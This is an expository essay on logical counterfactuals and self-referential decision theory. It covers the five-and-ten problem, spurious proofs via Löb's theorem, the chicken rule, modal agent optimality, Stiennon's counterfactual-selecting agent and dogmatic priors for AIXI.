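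Popper functions do impose one useful constraint: conditional on an action, the agent must have credence 1 in whatever the action logically entails. If the agent's description of the problem makes it a matter of logic that taking the ten yields ten dollars, then its expectation for taking the ten must be 10. Certainty about a matter of fact isn't enough, because an agent that has ruled out taking the ten can be certain that the note is genuine and still have credence zero that the note is genuine given that it takes the ten.

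### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

All this assumes that an agent has credences about its own actions while it is choosing between them. Isaac Levi denied this, arguing that an agent cannot predict its choice while deliberating about it. Wolfgang Spohn similarly held that a model of a decision should not assign probabilities to the acts open to the agent.

Part of their case is that an agent's bets on its own actions do not measure its credences. Many philosophers link an agent's credence in rain to the odds at which it would bet on rain, but an agent can make a bet on its own action come true. Suppose someone offers the agent with the two banknotes a ticket that pays a prize if it takes the five. If the prize is 1 dollar, the ticket is worthless to the agent, because taking the five would bring only 6 dollars in total and taking the ten brings 10. If the prize is 20 dollars,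 the agent should pay up to 15 dollars for the ticket and then take the five. The odds it would accept, measured as the ticket price divided by the prize, have gone from zero to three quarters, although it has learned nothing new about itself. They reflect what it would gain by making the bet come true.

Levi also argued that the theory of choice can become vacuous when an agent predicts its own choices. If an agent is certain that it will choose rationally and can work out which option is best, it must be certain that it will not take the others. If its options are only the actions it regards as possible, the others are no longer options, and the instruction to choose the best option rules nothing out.

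James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek defend credences about one's own actions. One reply to the betting argument is that offering a bet on an action changes the agent's reasons for taking it. This makes such bets a poor measure of the agent's credence, but it does not show that the agent has none. Joyce adds that the credence may change as the agent deliberates. An agent that comes to favour the ten becomes more confident of taking it, and this confidence rests on the decision it is making. Such credences are also useful, since an agent facing Newcomb's predictor needs one to estimate whether the opaque box is full.

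I find the defence persuasive that these credences exist, but neither side's answer determines what the agent expects from taking the ten.

If Levi and Spohn are right, a deliberating agent has no credence P(A=a) for any of its options, so the ratio formula cannot give a conditional expectation even for the action the agent goes on to take. The agent has to start with conditional credences, which the probability axioms do not determine. If their critics are right, the ratio formula works only until the agent becomes certain what it will do. Levi's view would at least prevent an agent from starting out certain that it will take the five and reasoning from there to taking it. But a program that can read its own code may be able to work out its action before it acts, and then it needs some way to evaluate the alternatives.

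### The five-and-ten problem

An agent of this kind can try to rely on proof instead of credences. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take a, I get u" and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. The agent then seems sure to take the ten-dollar note, because it can read the program that determines the payoffs and prove what each note yields.

Demski and Garrabrant use the two banknotes to show how this can fail. The payoff program returns 5 if the agent takes 5 and 10 if it takes 10. The agent is also a program, and each program can refer to the other's code. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "taking 5 yields x, and taking 10 yields y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise, it takes 10.

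One such sentence, S, is "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0". In formal logic, the second half is a material conditional, "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0", which is false only when the agent takes 10 and does not get 0. So although it looks plainly false, it is true if the agent does not take 10, and so is "if the agent takes 10, it gets a million". Demski and Garrabrant call a proof that relies on this a spurious proof.

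Suppose the agent finds a proof of S. It then takes 5 and gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take 10, so the second half is true as well. Finding the proof therefore makes S true. In the earlier examples, the agent's belief about the 10 was false but had never been tested. Here the agent has a valid proof of a true sentence, and it still gets 5 dollars instead of 10.

### How Löb's theorem closes the loop

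So far this shows only that if there were a proof of S, S would be true. It does not show that there is a proof. Löb's theorem supplies the missing step. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is also strong enough to describe how programs run. Write □P for "PA proves P". The theorem states:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

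According to the theorem, PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it proves anyway. This is surprising because mathematicians generally take PA to be sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences, so one might expect it to prove □P → P for every P.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. PA proves that L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that L is provable. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then P". PA can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L is provable, and therefore proves P. By the assumption □P → P, it follows that P. This shows that if L is provable, then P, which is equivalent to L. PA can carry out this argument, so L is provable, and P follows.

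For the five-and-ten problem, take P to be S:

1. Suppose that PA proves S. If the agent searches long enough, it finds a proof and takes 5.
2. The payoff program then returns 5, so "taking 5 yields 5" is true.
3. The agent does not take 10, so "taking 10 yields 0" is true.
4. Hence if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can follow steps 1 to 3 by inspecting the two programs, so PA proves □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. The agent finds a proof and takes 5.

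More time to think does not help this agent, because it falls into the trap by searching for long enough. A little doubt about its situation does not necessarily help either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem may go through the same reasoning about the case in which it does.

### Which proof comes first

The agent above treats its two options differently, since it takes 10 by default but needs a proof before it takes 5. A more even-handed agent would look for proofs about what its actions yield and then take the better action. Its choice can depend on which proofs it finds first. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that tries short proofs first takes 10, because the true payoffs can be proved in a few steps from the payoff program.

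This works only while the direct proof stays short. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) considers adding a long calculation to the part of the program that returns 10. A spurious proof can then be much shorter than a direct one, because it shows that this part of the program never runs and so doesn't have to work through the calculation. The post also describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate program and checks each one before acting on it. If that program is badly chosen or malicious, it can still lead the agent to the 5, because the proof it supplies is valid.

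A spurious proof harms the agent only if it makes the best action look worse than some other action. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the spurious proof leads the agent to take 5, which is now the right choice. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who knows she will take ten dollars rather than five. Asked what would happen if she took the five, she can only suppose that she would have to be blind to do so. Her prediction is absurd, but she still takes the ten.

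It also matters whether the spurious proof gives too high or too low a figure. Suppose PA proved that the agent does not take 5, and the agent concluded that taking 5 yields a million. The agent would then take 5, so PA would have proved something false, which cannot happen if PA is sound. A sound system can prove only the true payoff for the action the agent takes, so the agent is always correct about that action. A figure that is too low keeps the agent from taking the action, so the conditional remains true.

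*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how the order of search determines the agent's choice. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops, and therefore whether any sentence has a proof. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

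The recorded payoff for an action is always either the true payoff or the first figure the agent tried. If PA proves a false payoff for an action, then, since it also proves the true one, it proves that the agent does not take the action. It then proves every payoff for it, including whichever figure comes first in the order. With true payoffs of 5 and 10, and leaving ties aside, the agent takes the five exactly when the first figure it tries for the ten is lower than both 5 and the first figure it tries for the five:

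| First figure tried for the five | First figure tried for the ten | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | five |
| 4 | 3 | five |
| 0 | 3 | ten |
| 10 | 10 | ten |

In the third row, Löb's theorem leads the agent to the better choice. If PA proved that the agent does not take the five, the agent would record 0 for the five and at least 3 for the ten, so it would not take the five. By the theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent does not take the five, and the agent takes the ten with a spurious 0 recorded for the five.

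Benson-Tilsen also proves that a search order guarantees the best choice, whatever the true payoffs are, if and only if it tries the highest possible payoff first for every action. With such an order, if PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would record the highest payoff for that action and then take an action for which it had recorded the highest payoff. Because PA is sound, the action taken would yield that payoff.

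### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a more direct remedy. Before looking at payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action. This is usually called "playing chicken with the universe".

If the system is sound, the agent never uses the chicken rule. A proof that the agent does not take 10 would cause it to take 10, making the conclusion false. No such proof exists, so the agent cannot use one to show that taking 10 yields nothing. The rule breaks the earlier loop at its first step. Suppose PA proved S. PA also proves from the payoff program that taking 10 yields 10, so it would prove that the agent does not take 10, and the chicken rule would make the agent take 10. A proof of S would therefore no longer lead the agent to take 5, and S would be false.

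In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) builds the chicken rule into an agent and applies the agent to Newcomb's problem. UDT is updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009, in which the agent picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything. Slepnev's agent, which makes only one choice, applies the chicken rule, then searches for a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest. In this version, the predictor runs the agent's own program to decide whether to fill the opaque box. From the payoff program alone, the agent's formal system proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000 dollars and that taking both yields 1,000. It proves no other payoffs, since a second payoff for either action would imply that the agent does not take that action, so the agent takes one box.

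The rule protects an agent only when it is reasoning about itself. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) judge a different agent's options using the search that starts with the best outcomes. This search has the same effect as the rule. The other agent always takes "Low", which pays 1, although "Med" would pay 2 and "High" 3. PA proves that the agent never takes "Med", and so proves that if the agent takes "Med" it gets 3. If the search reaches "Med" before "High", it selects "Med" as the best action. No contradiction arises, because the other agent still takes "Low" whatever the search returns.

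Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about the rule even where it works, because it makes the agent undermine its own self-knowledge. He doubts whether an agent able to rewrite its program would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents with credences. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this might only raise the action's probability from zero to something infinitesimal. The problem of spurious proofs would then be replaced by the original problem of conditioning on an action the agent has almost ruled out.

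### What the optimality theorems assume

Slepnev concludes from his construction that if the agent's formal system proves that some action is optimal, the agent takes it. He assumes that the system is sound, that it proves some payoff for every action, and that the agent has a halting oracle, which no real computer has. Soares and Fallenstein defend a similar idealisation by arguing that the aim is to define the best choice, leaving aside how to compute it.

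The assumption about provable payoffs matters more, because "optimal" here means optimal according to what the system can prove. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case in which PA proves too little. Action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it yields 10.

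Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA has proved that taking it yields 10. PA also proves that the agent takes it, so PA proves that the payoff is 10 and hence that PA is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system like PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. This argument can be carried out within PA, so PA proves that taking action 1 yields 0, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Yet almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, in which case action 1 would apparently have yielded 10. The example counts against using proof length to separate real counterfactuals from spurious ones. The Troll Bridge problem has a similar structure.

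The agent would do better here with a stronger set of axioms. If we add "PA is consistent" to PA, the agent can prove in the enlarged system that action 1 yields 10, so it takes action 1. Benja Fallenstein's optimality theorem generalises this remedy. It uses a version of the agent that Slepnev formulated in provability logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a modal logic for what arithmetical theories can express about their own provability. This modal agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

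The theorem covers provably fair decision problems, meaning those where PA proves that any two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. For every such problem expressible in provability logic, there is a finite set of true axioms that, when added to PA, makes the modal agent get the best outcome any agent could get.

To prove this, Fallenstein adds the true table of actions and outcomes as an axiom, which lets the agent prove that the best action leads to the best attainable outcome. The agent cannot prove that any action leads to something better. If it could, it would take that action, and because the axioms are true, it would get an outcome better than the best attainable one, which is impossible.

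Alone, this result is close to the trivial, problem-by-problem kind of optimality, since the added axiom contains the answer. It still shows that true information is enough for this agent to choose optimally, without spurious proofs interfering. The agent in the five-and-ten problem could read off both payoffs, but a spurious proof led it to choose the smaller one.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff later found that the added axioms don't have to mention the particular problem. They can come from a single series stating that PA is consistent, that PA with that axiom added is consistent, and so on. For each provably fair problem, every system far enough along the series works. Whoever chooses the system no longer has to know the best action, only that the system is strong enough for the problem.

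No single system in the series is strong enough for every fair problem. For any modal decision theory T, Fallenstein constructs a problem in which an agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the action T would take there, and the best outcome if it takes any other. The problem is fair because the outcome depends only on the agent's action. T therefore gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial program that always takes a different action gets the best. A modal agent with stronger axioms can work out what T does and choose differently, but it fails on another fair problem.

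Outside the class of fair problems, the agent can go wrong even when PA proves exactly one payoff for each action. Fallenstein gives a case in which action 2 has a middling payoff. Action 1 has the highest payoff, unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it has the lowest. If PA is sound and the agent takes action 1, there is no such proof, so action 1 seems better. But the agent searches from the best outcome down, which works like the chicken rule, and PA can show that the agent would take action 1 only if there were a proof that it does not. PA therefore proves that taking action 1 yields the lowest payoff, and the agent takes action 2.

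## Choosing the counterfactual that maximises expected utility

An agent that has ruled out an action may have no usable estimate of what the action would yield. Even if it had the correct probability for every outcome of every action, those probabilities would not determine which outcomes of one action go with which outcomes of another. An agent that has learned something about its situation therefore cannot tell from the probabilities alone what a different action would lead to in that situation.

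### Matching outcomes across actions

A player guesses heads on a covered coin, and the coin turns out to be tails. Nisan Stiennon, in *counterfactuals thick and thin*, points out that the probabilities do not settle whether she would have won by guessing tails. Presumably she would have, since the coin would still have been tails. But we could instead hold fixed the fact that her guess and the coin differ. If she had then guessed tails, the coin would have been heads and she would have lost again.

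| | She guesses heads | She guesses tails, coin held fixed | She guesses tails, difference held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | coin is heads, she wins | coin is heads, she loses | coin is tails, she wins |
| Second state | coin is tails, she loses | coin is tails, she wins | coin is heads, she loses |

The two states are equally likely, so she wins half the time in every column. Someone who watched many rounds, with guesses of both heads and tails, would see the same frequencies whichever of the last two columns was right.

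Stiennon calls each of these ways of matching outcomes a thin counterfactual. When the hidden variable takes a few equally likely values, a thin counterfactual is a choice, for each action, of how to permute those values. In the table, guessing tails either leaves the coin's two values alone or swaps them. The most general version of the definition starts from the probability P(y if a) of each outcome y under each action a. A thin counterfactual adds a hidden variable z, whose distribution does not depend on the action, and probabilities for the outcomes given both a and z. These have to average out to the original figures:

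Σ_z P(z) · P(y if a, z) = P(y if a)

Usually many choices of z satisfy this equation. A thick counterfactual is a concept that singles out one of them as correct. Pearl's causal models supply one, since they specify that a guess does not affect the coin. Stiennon wanted one that would also work for an agent reasoning about its own program. Such an agent has probabilities for mathematical statements but no causal model of them, and he knew of no formalised thick concept for this setting. One reader suggested holding the simpler variable fixed, but conceded that the ordering is arbitrary, because one can treat the difference between guess and coin as basic and define the coin in terms of the guess and that difference.

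Statisticians meet the same gap when they study treatments. A joint distribution that agrees with the known distribution for each treatment is called a coupling. Data on the separate treatments do not determine the coupling because, as *Estimating Functionals of the Joint Distribution of Potential Outcomes with Optimal Transport* (2023) explains, nobody ever observes one person's outcome both with and without a treatment. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives an example with a drug trial. The average health score of patients on dose t is m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14), and individual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. Alice received dose 4 and scored 5, compared with an average of 7.8. The average on dose 6 is 9.7. If patients keep their rank from one dose to another, Alice would have scored 6.9 on dose 6. If the ranks reverse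 between these doses, she would have scored 12.6. A perfect trial would fit both models equally well. De Lara calls the choice between them arbitrary and unfalsifiable, but he thinks people need to make such choices because concepts such as harm and individual fairness depend on them. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that causal analysis should leave out such "metaphysical" questions.

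*Counterfactual World Models* (Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku, 2026) proves that world models, which are learned predictors of what follows an action, cannot determine from data alone what another action would have led to, however much data they have and however they learn from it. Relabelling the hidden noise separately for each action changes no prediction about actual outcomes, provided that the relabelling preserves the noise's distribution. Suppose a hidden number U is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One action yields U, and the other might yield either U or 1 − U. After seeing 0.9 from the first action, we would infer that the second would have yielded 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other. The paper recovers counterfactuals by assuming that actions and disturbances act as separate physical forces, so that over a short time a disturbance has nearly the same effect whatever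 the action. If the second action yields 1 − U, the expected squared error under this assumption is four times what it would be if we ignored the observed outcome and predicted 0.5.

If an agent chooses before it learns anything about the hidden state, the way outcomes of different actions match up doesn't change any action's expected utility, which is an average over the states. The matching matters once the agent has an observation that depends on the state, because the agent must then decide which outcomes of each action go with that observation.

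### An agent that picks its own counterfactual

In 2018 Stiennon described an agent that treats this matching as something to choose, and that chooses by expected utility. A small game will serve as the example throughout. It has two equally likely states and two actions, both numbered 1 and 2. The payoff is 1 if the action has the same number as the state and 0 otherwise. A round of the game, or of any other problem in Stiennon's family, runs as follows:

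1. Chance selects a hidden state, with every state equally likely. Independently, with probability e, chance forces the agent to explore by taking one of the n actions at random. Otherwise the agent is free to choose.
2. The agent receives an observation, which encodes both the state and whether chance is forcing an action, and if so which one. Each combination has its own observation, but the agent does not know the code.
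3. The agent also receives a prior P, a probability distribution over exploration, observations, actions and payoffs. The prior is accurate, even about how the agent itself responds to each observation.
4. The agent reports a counterfactual expectation C(a) for every action.
5. If the agent is free, it takes the action with the highest C(a), and if several tie, one of those.
6. The payoff depends only on the action and the state.

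The game with two states has six possible observations: two when the agent is free, two when chance forces action 1, and two when chance forces action 2. The agent can tell from P which group each observation belongs to, but not which observations from different groups share a state.

The third step looks circular, since P must describe behaviour that depends on P. Stiennon resolves this with a reflective oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced these oracles so that game theory could treat other players as an ordinary part of an agent's environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) describes such an oracle as selecting a fixed point for beliefs that refer to one another. Here a fixed point is a prior P such that an agent given P behaves exactly as P describes. When two actions tie, the agent may have to choose between them with particular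 probabilities for this to hold.

Once a free agent has its observation, it again divides by zero for any action it never takes freely. It could ignore the observation and rely on the prior, in which exploration gives every action a positive probability, but it would then know nothing about the state and would win the game only half the time. The agent needs to use what the observation reveals about the state but not what it reveals about exploration.

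An earlier design, in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, tried to do this by constructing a variable that carries as much information as possible about the world while remaining independent of the agent's action. Its author later added a note saying that the article has major flaws and that much of the result depended on which information the construction started from. Stiennon offered the 2018 agent to replace this design.

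### How the agent calculates C(a)

A candidate counterfactual in Stiennon's agent is a guess at the code. For each action, it pairs every observation the agent can receive when free with one that comes with forced play of that action, on the assumption that both arise in the same state. Each forced observation must be used exactly once. We can call the average payoff after a forced observation an exploration record. In the example game, each action has two exploration records, 1 and 0.

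Suppose the agent is free and has observation o. For an action a, let x be the exploration record that the candidate assigns to o. Let p be the probability, according to P, that the agent takes a when it sees o, and let y be the payoff it gets on average when it does. Then

C(a) = [(e/n) · x + (1 − e) · p · y] / [(e/n) + (1 − e) · p]

This is a conditional expectation given the action and the supposed state. In that state, the agent takes action a either because it is forced to at random, with probability e/n, or because it chooses a freely, with probability (1 − e) · p. The formula weights the payoffs from the two cases by these probabilities. The denominator is never zero because e is positive. If the agent never chooses a freely, C(a) equals the exploration record x.

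If the candidate has the code right, then x and y both equal the true payoff of a in the actual state, and C(a) is correct for every action, including those the agent never takes freely. If the candidate is wrong, x may come from another state.

The agent scores each candidate before taking its observation into account:

V = e · (average payoff of forced actions) + (1 − e) · (average of the highest C(a) over free observations)

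It adopts the candidate with the highest V and reports the expectations that follow from it. V is supposed to measure the utility the agent would get if it used that candidate, which is itself a counterfactual claim. Stiennon answers that the agent is a program, and that programs have their own thick notion of what would happen on different inputs. But his calculation keeps P fixed. It measures the utility expected under a candidate given how the agent actually behaves, and adopting the candidate might change that behaviour.

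### Accuracy about the chosen action

Stiennon's first theorem bounds the error in the agent's expectation for the action it takes, which is the only expectation it can check. If no payoff exceeds Umax in size and the agent is free, then with probability at least 1 − √e, this expectation differs from the action's true expected payoff in the actual state by less than 4 · Umax · √e.

By the formula above, the error in C(a) is the difference between x and y, multiplied by the fraction of a's occurrences that are due to exploration. This fraction is small unless the agent rarely takes a after observation o. Actions that it takes with probability √e/n or less together make up at most √e of its choices, which is why the theorem has an exception.

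The guarantee is useful only if the agent explores very rarely. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and e = 0.1, the error bound is about 1.26, which is larger than the range of payoffs. With e = 0.0001, the error is below 0.04 at least 99% of the time.

The proof works for any candidate the agent might use, right or wrong.

### A wrong counterfactual in the example game

Let e = 0.1 in the game with two states. An agent that always chooses correctly when free gets 1 on those occasions and averages 0.5 when it explores, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is the highest any agent can achieve.

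Now suppose that the agent, instead of choosing its counterfactual, must use a particular wrong one, which assigns every exploration record to the opposite state. Suppose also that it always chooses wrongly when free. In either state, the wrong action has paid 0 whenever the agent chose it. The exploration record assigned to it is 1, because the same action is correct in the opposite state. The correct action has an exploration record of 0, and the agent never takes it freely. Hence

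C(wrong action) = (0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) / (0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.053

C(correct action) = (0.05 × 0) / 0.05 = 0

The arrangement is stable in the sense that the agent prefers the wrong action and the prior P implies that it does. The agent's expected utility is only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. It expects a utility of 0.053 from an action that yields 0, and its estimate for the action it rejects is off by 1.

The same counterfactual also permits good behaviour. Let q be the probability that the agent chooses correctly when free. Then C(correct action) = 0.9q / (0.05 + 0.9q) and C(wrong action) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9(1 − q)). The agent can mix the two actions only if these are equal, which gives q² − q + 0.0031 ≈ 0 and two solutions. If the agent behaves alike in both states, there are three stable arrangements:

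| Probability of choosing correctly when free | C(correct action) | C(wrong action) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 0.997 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.947 |

The table does not include an agent that always chooses correctly. An agent that took the wrong action only when exploring would expect 1 from that action and 0.947 from the correct one. It has to choose wrongly about three times in a thousand, because those failures lower its expectation for the wrong action to match that for the correct one. An agent stuck with the wrong counterfactual may therefore get almost the best possible result or almost nothing.

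### Why the selection step rejects it

Stiennon's agent may choose among four candidates in this game, since it can assign the records of each action to the right states or to the opposite ones. Suppose P describes an agent that always chooses wrongly. The candidates then score as follows:

| Actions whose records the candidate assigns to the opposite state | Highest C(a), averaged over free observations | V |
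|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 0.95 |
| action 1 only | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| action 2 only | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| both | 0.053 | 0.097 |

The true counterfactual has the highest score by a wide margin, so the agent adopts it and chooses correctly. But then P no longer describes the agent, so always choosing wrongly is not stable. The near-optimal mixture also fails, because the wrong counterfactual gives 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90, which is less than 0.95.

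The only stable arrangement is for the agent to choose correctly every time it is free, which yields exactly 0.95. If P describes such an agent, the wrong counterfactual also scores 0.95, because it assigns a payoff of 1 to the wrong action and none of the agent's free choices contradict this. But if the agent used that counterfactual even occasionally, it would sometimes take the wrong action and get 0. This would lower the assigned payoff below 1 and break the tie in favour of the true counterfactual.

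### The optimality theorem and a gap in its proof

Stiennon's second theorem states that the agent gets the highest possible utility in every problem of this family:

E(U) = e · (average payoff of forced actions) + (1 − e) · (average over states of the best payoff in that state)

The true counterfactual gives correct expectations for all actions, so its score V equals the right-hand side, which is the optimum. The agent adopts a candidate with the highest score, which is therefore at least V. The proof then equates this score with the agent's actual expected utility. Since no agent can exceed the optimum, both scores and the actual expected utility must equal it.

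The last step is approximate because it replaces the payoff the agent gets from its chosen action with the payoff it expects, and the first theorem establishes only that these are close. They differ whenever the adopted candidate assigns the chosen action a record from a state where that action has a different payoff.

A bound on the total error limits how much expected utility the agent can lose. For a given observation, the error in C(a) is at most (e/n) · R / [(e/n) + (1 − e) · p], where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. The agent takes a freely with probability (1 − e) · p. Multiplying the two gives less than (e/n) · R, and summing over the n actions gives at most e · R. The agent's expected utility therefore falls short of the optimum by at most e · R, which vanishes as exploration becomes rare. In the game above there is no shortfall, because the optimal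 payoff of 1 is also the highest payoff any candidate can assign. The adopted candidate has to assign 1 to the chosen action after every free observation, and it can do so only if that action yields 1.

In other games the shortfall is real. Let e = 0.2, and let both actions pay 0 in state 2. In state 1, action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays 0.9. The agent should always take action 1 in state 1, and in state 2 its choice makes no difference. But a wrong candidate can assign a good record to state 2, where nothing pays, and so promise more than the truth. This is a mild form of wishful thinking, and the agent's real experience with an action limits it only so far as the agent takes that action. In the one stable arrangement, the figures are:

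| Actions whose records the candidate assigns to the opposite state | Highest C(a) in state 1 | Highest C(a) in state 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 (action 1) | 0 (either) | 0.500 |
| action 1 only | 0.9 (action 2) | 0.25 (action 1) | 0.575 |
| action 2 only | 1 (action 1) | 0.15 (action 2) | 0.575 |
| both | 0.83 (action 1) | 0.25 (action 1) | 0.542 |

The agent adopts the second candidate with probability 3/8 and the third with probability 5/8, and it never adopts the true one. In state 1 it therefore takes the inferior action with probability 3/8 when it is free to choose. Its expected utility is 0.48, while the optimum is 0.495. The loss of 0.015 is well within the bound of e · R = 0.2, but the theorem's equality is false as stated.

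### What the set of candidates contributes

Even in its approximate form, the theorem establishes more than trivial, problem-by-problem optimality, because the agent follows one rule in every problem of the family without being told the code. The agent does receive an accurate prior, which includes the results of forcing each action in each state.

The result also requires the true counterfactual to be among the beliefs the agent may choose from. Stiennon guarantees this by stipulating that observations encode only exploration and the state, that these two are independent, and that payoffs depend only on the action and the state. If the only counterfactual available were the one that swaps every record, always choosing wrongly would again be stable.

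Letting the agent choose any beliefs it liked would be no better. The beliefs with the highest expected utility would assign the top payoff to every action in every state. All actions would tie, and the agent could take the worst one every time while expecting the top payoff. The candidates avoid this partly because their figures for untested actions have to come from what happened under exploration. The formula for C(a) also mixes in the real payoff of any action the agent takes freely, so the more often the agent takes an overrated action, the closer its expectation comes to the real payoff.

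By contrast, the repaired proof barely depends on the requirement that each candidate use every forced observation exactly once. The bound of e · R still holds if a candidate uses one exploration record for several states, as long as the true counterfactual remains available. Stiennon says his notion of a thin counterfactual is more specific than it needs to be.

### Problems outside the theorem's reach

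Because payoffs depend only on the action and the state, the environment cannot represent problems such as Troll Bridge, in which it matters why the agent acted. In the version in *Musings on Exploration*, staying put is worth 0.5 and crossing a bridge is worth 1, but a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent is exploring, which makes crossing worth 0. Stiennon says that if the framework were extended to include this problem, his agent would avoid crossing. If the agent crosses only when exploring, every recorded payoff for crossing is 0, so it has no better counterfactual to choose. Stiennon suspects that exploring at every stage of the agent's reasoning might solve the problem, but he had not worked this out when he wrote.

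Stiennon reports a second failure in counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for a small sum. If it lands heads, she gives the agent a much larger sum, provided she predicts that it would have paid on tails. An agent that could commit before the toss would commit to paying. Stiennon's agent resembles an updateless agent in that it selects its counterfactual by expected utility before considering its observation. But it then uses the observation to infer the state and evaluates what each action yields in that state. On tails, paying only loses money, so the agent refuses.

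Stiennon considers this refusal a defect and says that his agent has only one of two types of updatelessness, which *two types of updatelessness* calls all-upside and mixed-upside. In a mixed-upside case such as counterfactual mugging, the agent gives something up so that it would have done better had events gone differently. The post says we actually want the all-upside type and argues that the mixed-upside type fails under logical uncertainty, for example when the predictor decides by an unknown mathematical fact instead of a coin. On that view, the refusal is a less serious defect than Stiennon thinks.

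## Priors that make any policy optimal, and problems where every choice looks bad

Stiennon's agent starts with an accurate prior and only has to work out which observations share a state. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings needs a prior over all the environments it might be in, and this prior fixes what the agent expects from every action after every history. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that even a very broad prior leaves plenty of room for beliefs tailored to a particular choice.

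### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced the idealised agent AIXI in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history so far and the latest action. AIXI's prior gives some weight to every computable environment, and more to those with shorter programs. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of a very capable learner.

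Because the agent's actions are inputs to the environment, AIXI has an expectation for every action without needing any credence about what it will do. It therefore never divides by zero, whereas an agent following EDT may. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment.

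The prior depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. For an agent that only predicts a sequence, and sees the right answer after every guess, the choice of language hardly matters, since it affects the number of mistakes by at most a constant. But AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of language can drastically change how AIXI behaves.

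### The dogmatic prior

We can build a dogmatic prior for any computable policy p, starting from any prior of the kind AIXI uses, which we will call the ordinary prior. We add one environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows p. Once the agent departs from p, this environment gives zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among all computable environments in proportion to their ordinary weights, so it still rules out none of them.

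The value of a policy is its expected future reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that p has a value of 0.3 under the ordinary prior. The agent compares

Value of following p = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3

Value of departing from p ≤ 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

Even if departing from p earned the maximum reward forever in every ordinary environment, as in the second line, it would still be worth less than following p, so the agent follows p.

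The agent's later observations do not change the comparison. The hell environment and the ordinary prior gave the same probability to whatever happened, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 0.9 and 0.1, even after a million steps. The agent learns what p yields, and its estimate of its own future reward converges to the truth, but it never finds out that another action would have given a reward of 1 at every step.

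The argument works as long as the value of p stays above 0.1. If a run of poor rewards lowers the agent's estimate of that value below 0.1, departing from p may become worth the risk. This threshold corresponds to the limit m in the one-shot construction. It can't be zero, because every computable environment must keep some weight. But for any computable policy and any threshold above zero, Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which AIXI follows the policy as long as the policy's value exceeds the threshold.

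If the agent has a finite lifetime, there are only finitely many histories, so one can set the threshold below the policy's value at all of them. Every policy is then uniquely optimal under some prior. A different prior makes all policies equally good. Suppose that the agent has two actions and believes that someone tossed a coin in advance for each step of its life, and that the two actions swap effects at every step whose coin landed tails. Each coin affects only one step, so the agent can't learn anything about the next step from past ones, and both actions always have the same prospects.

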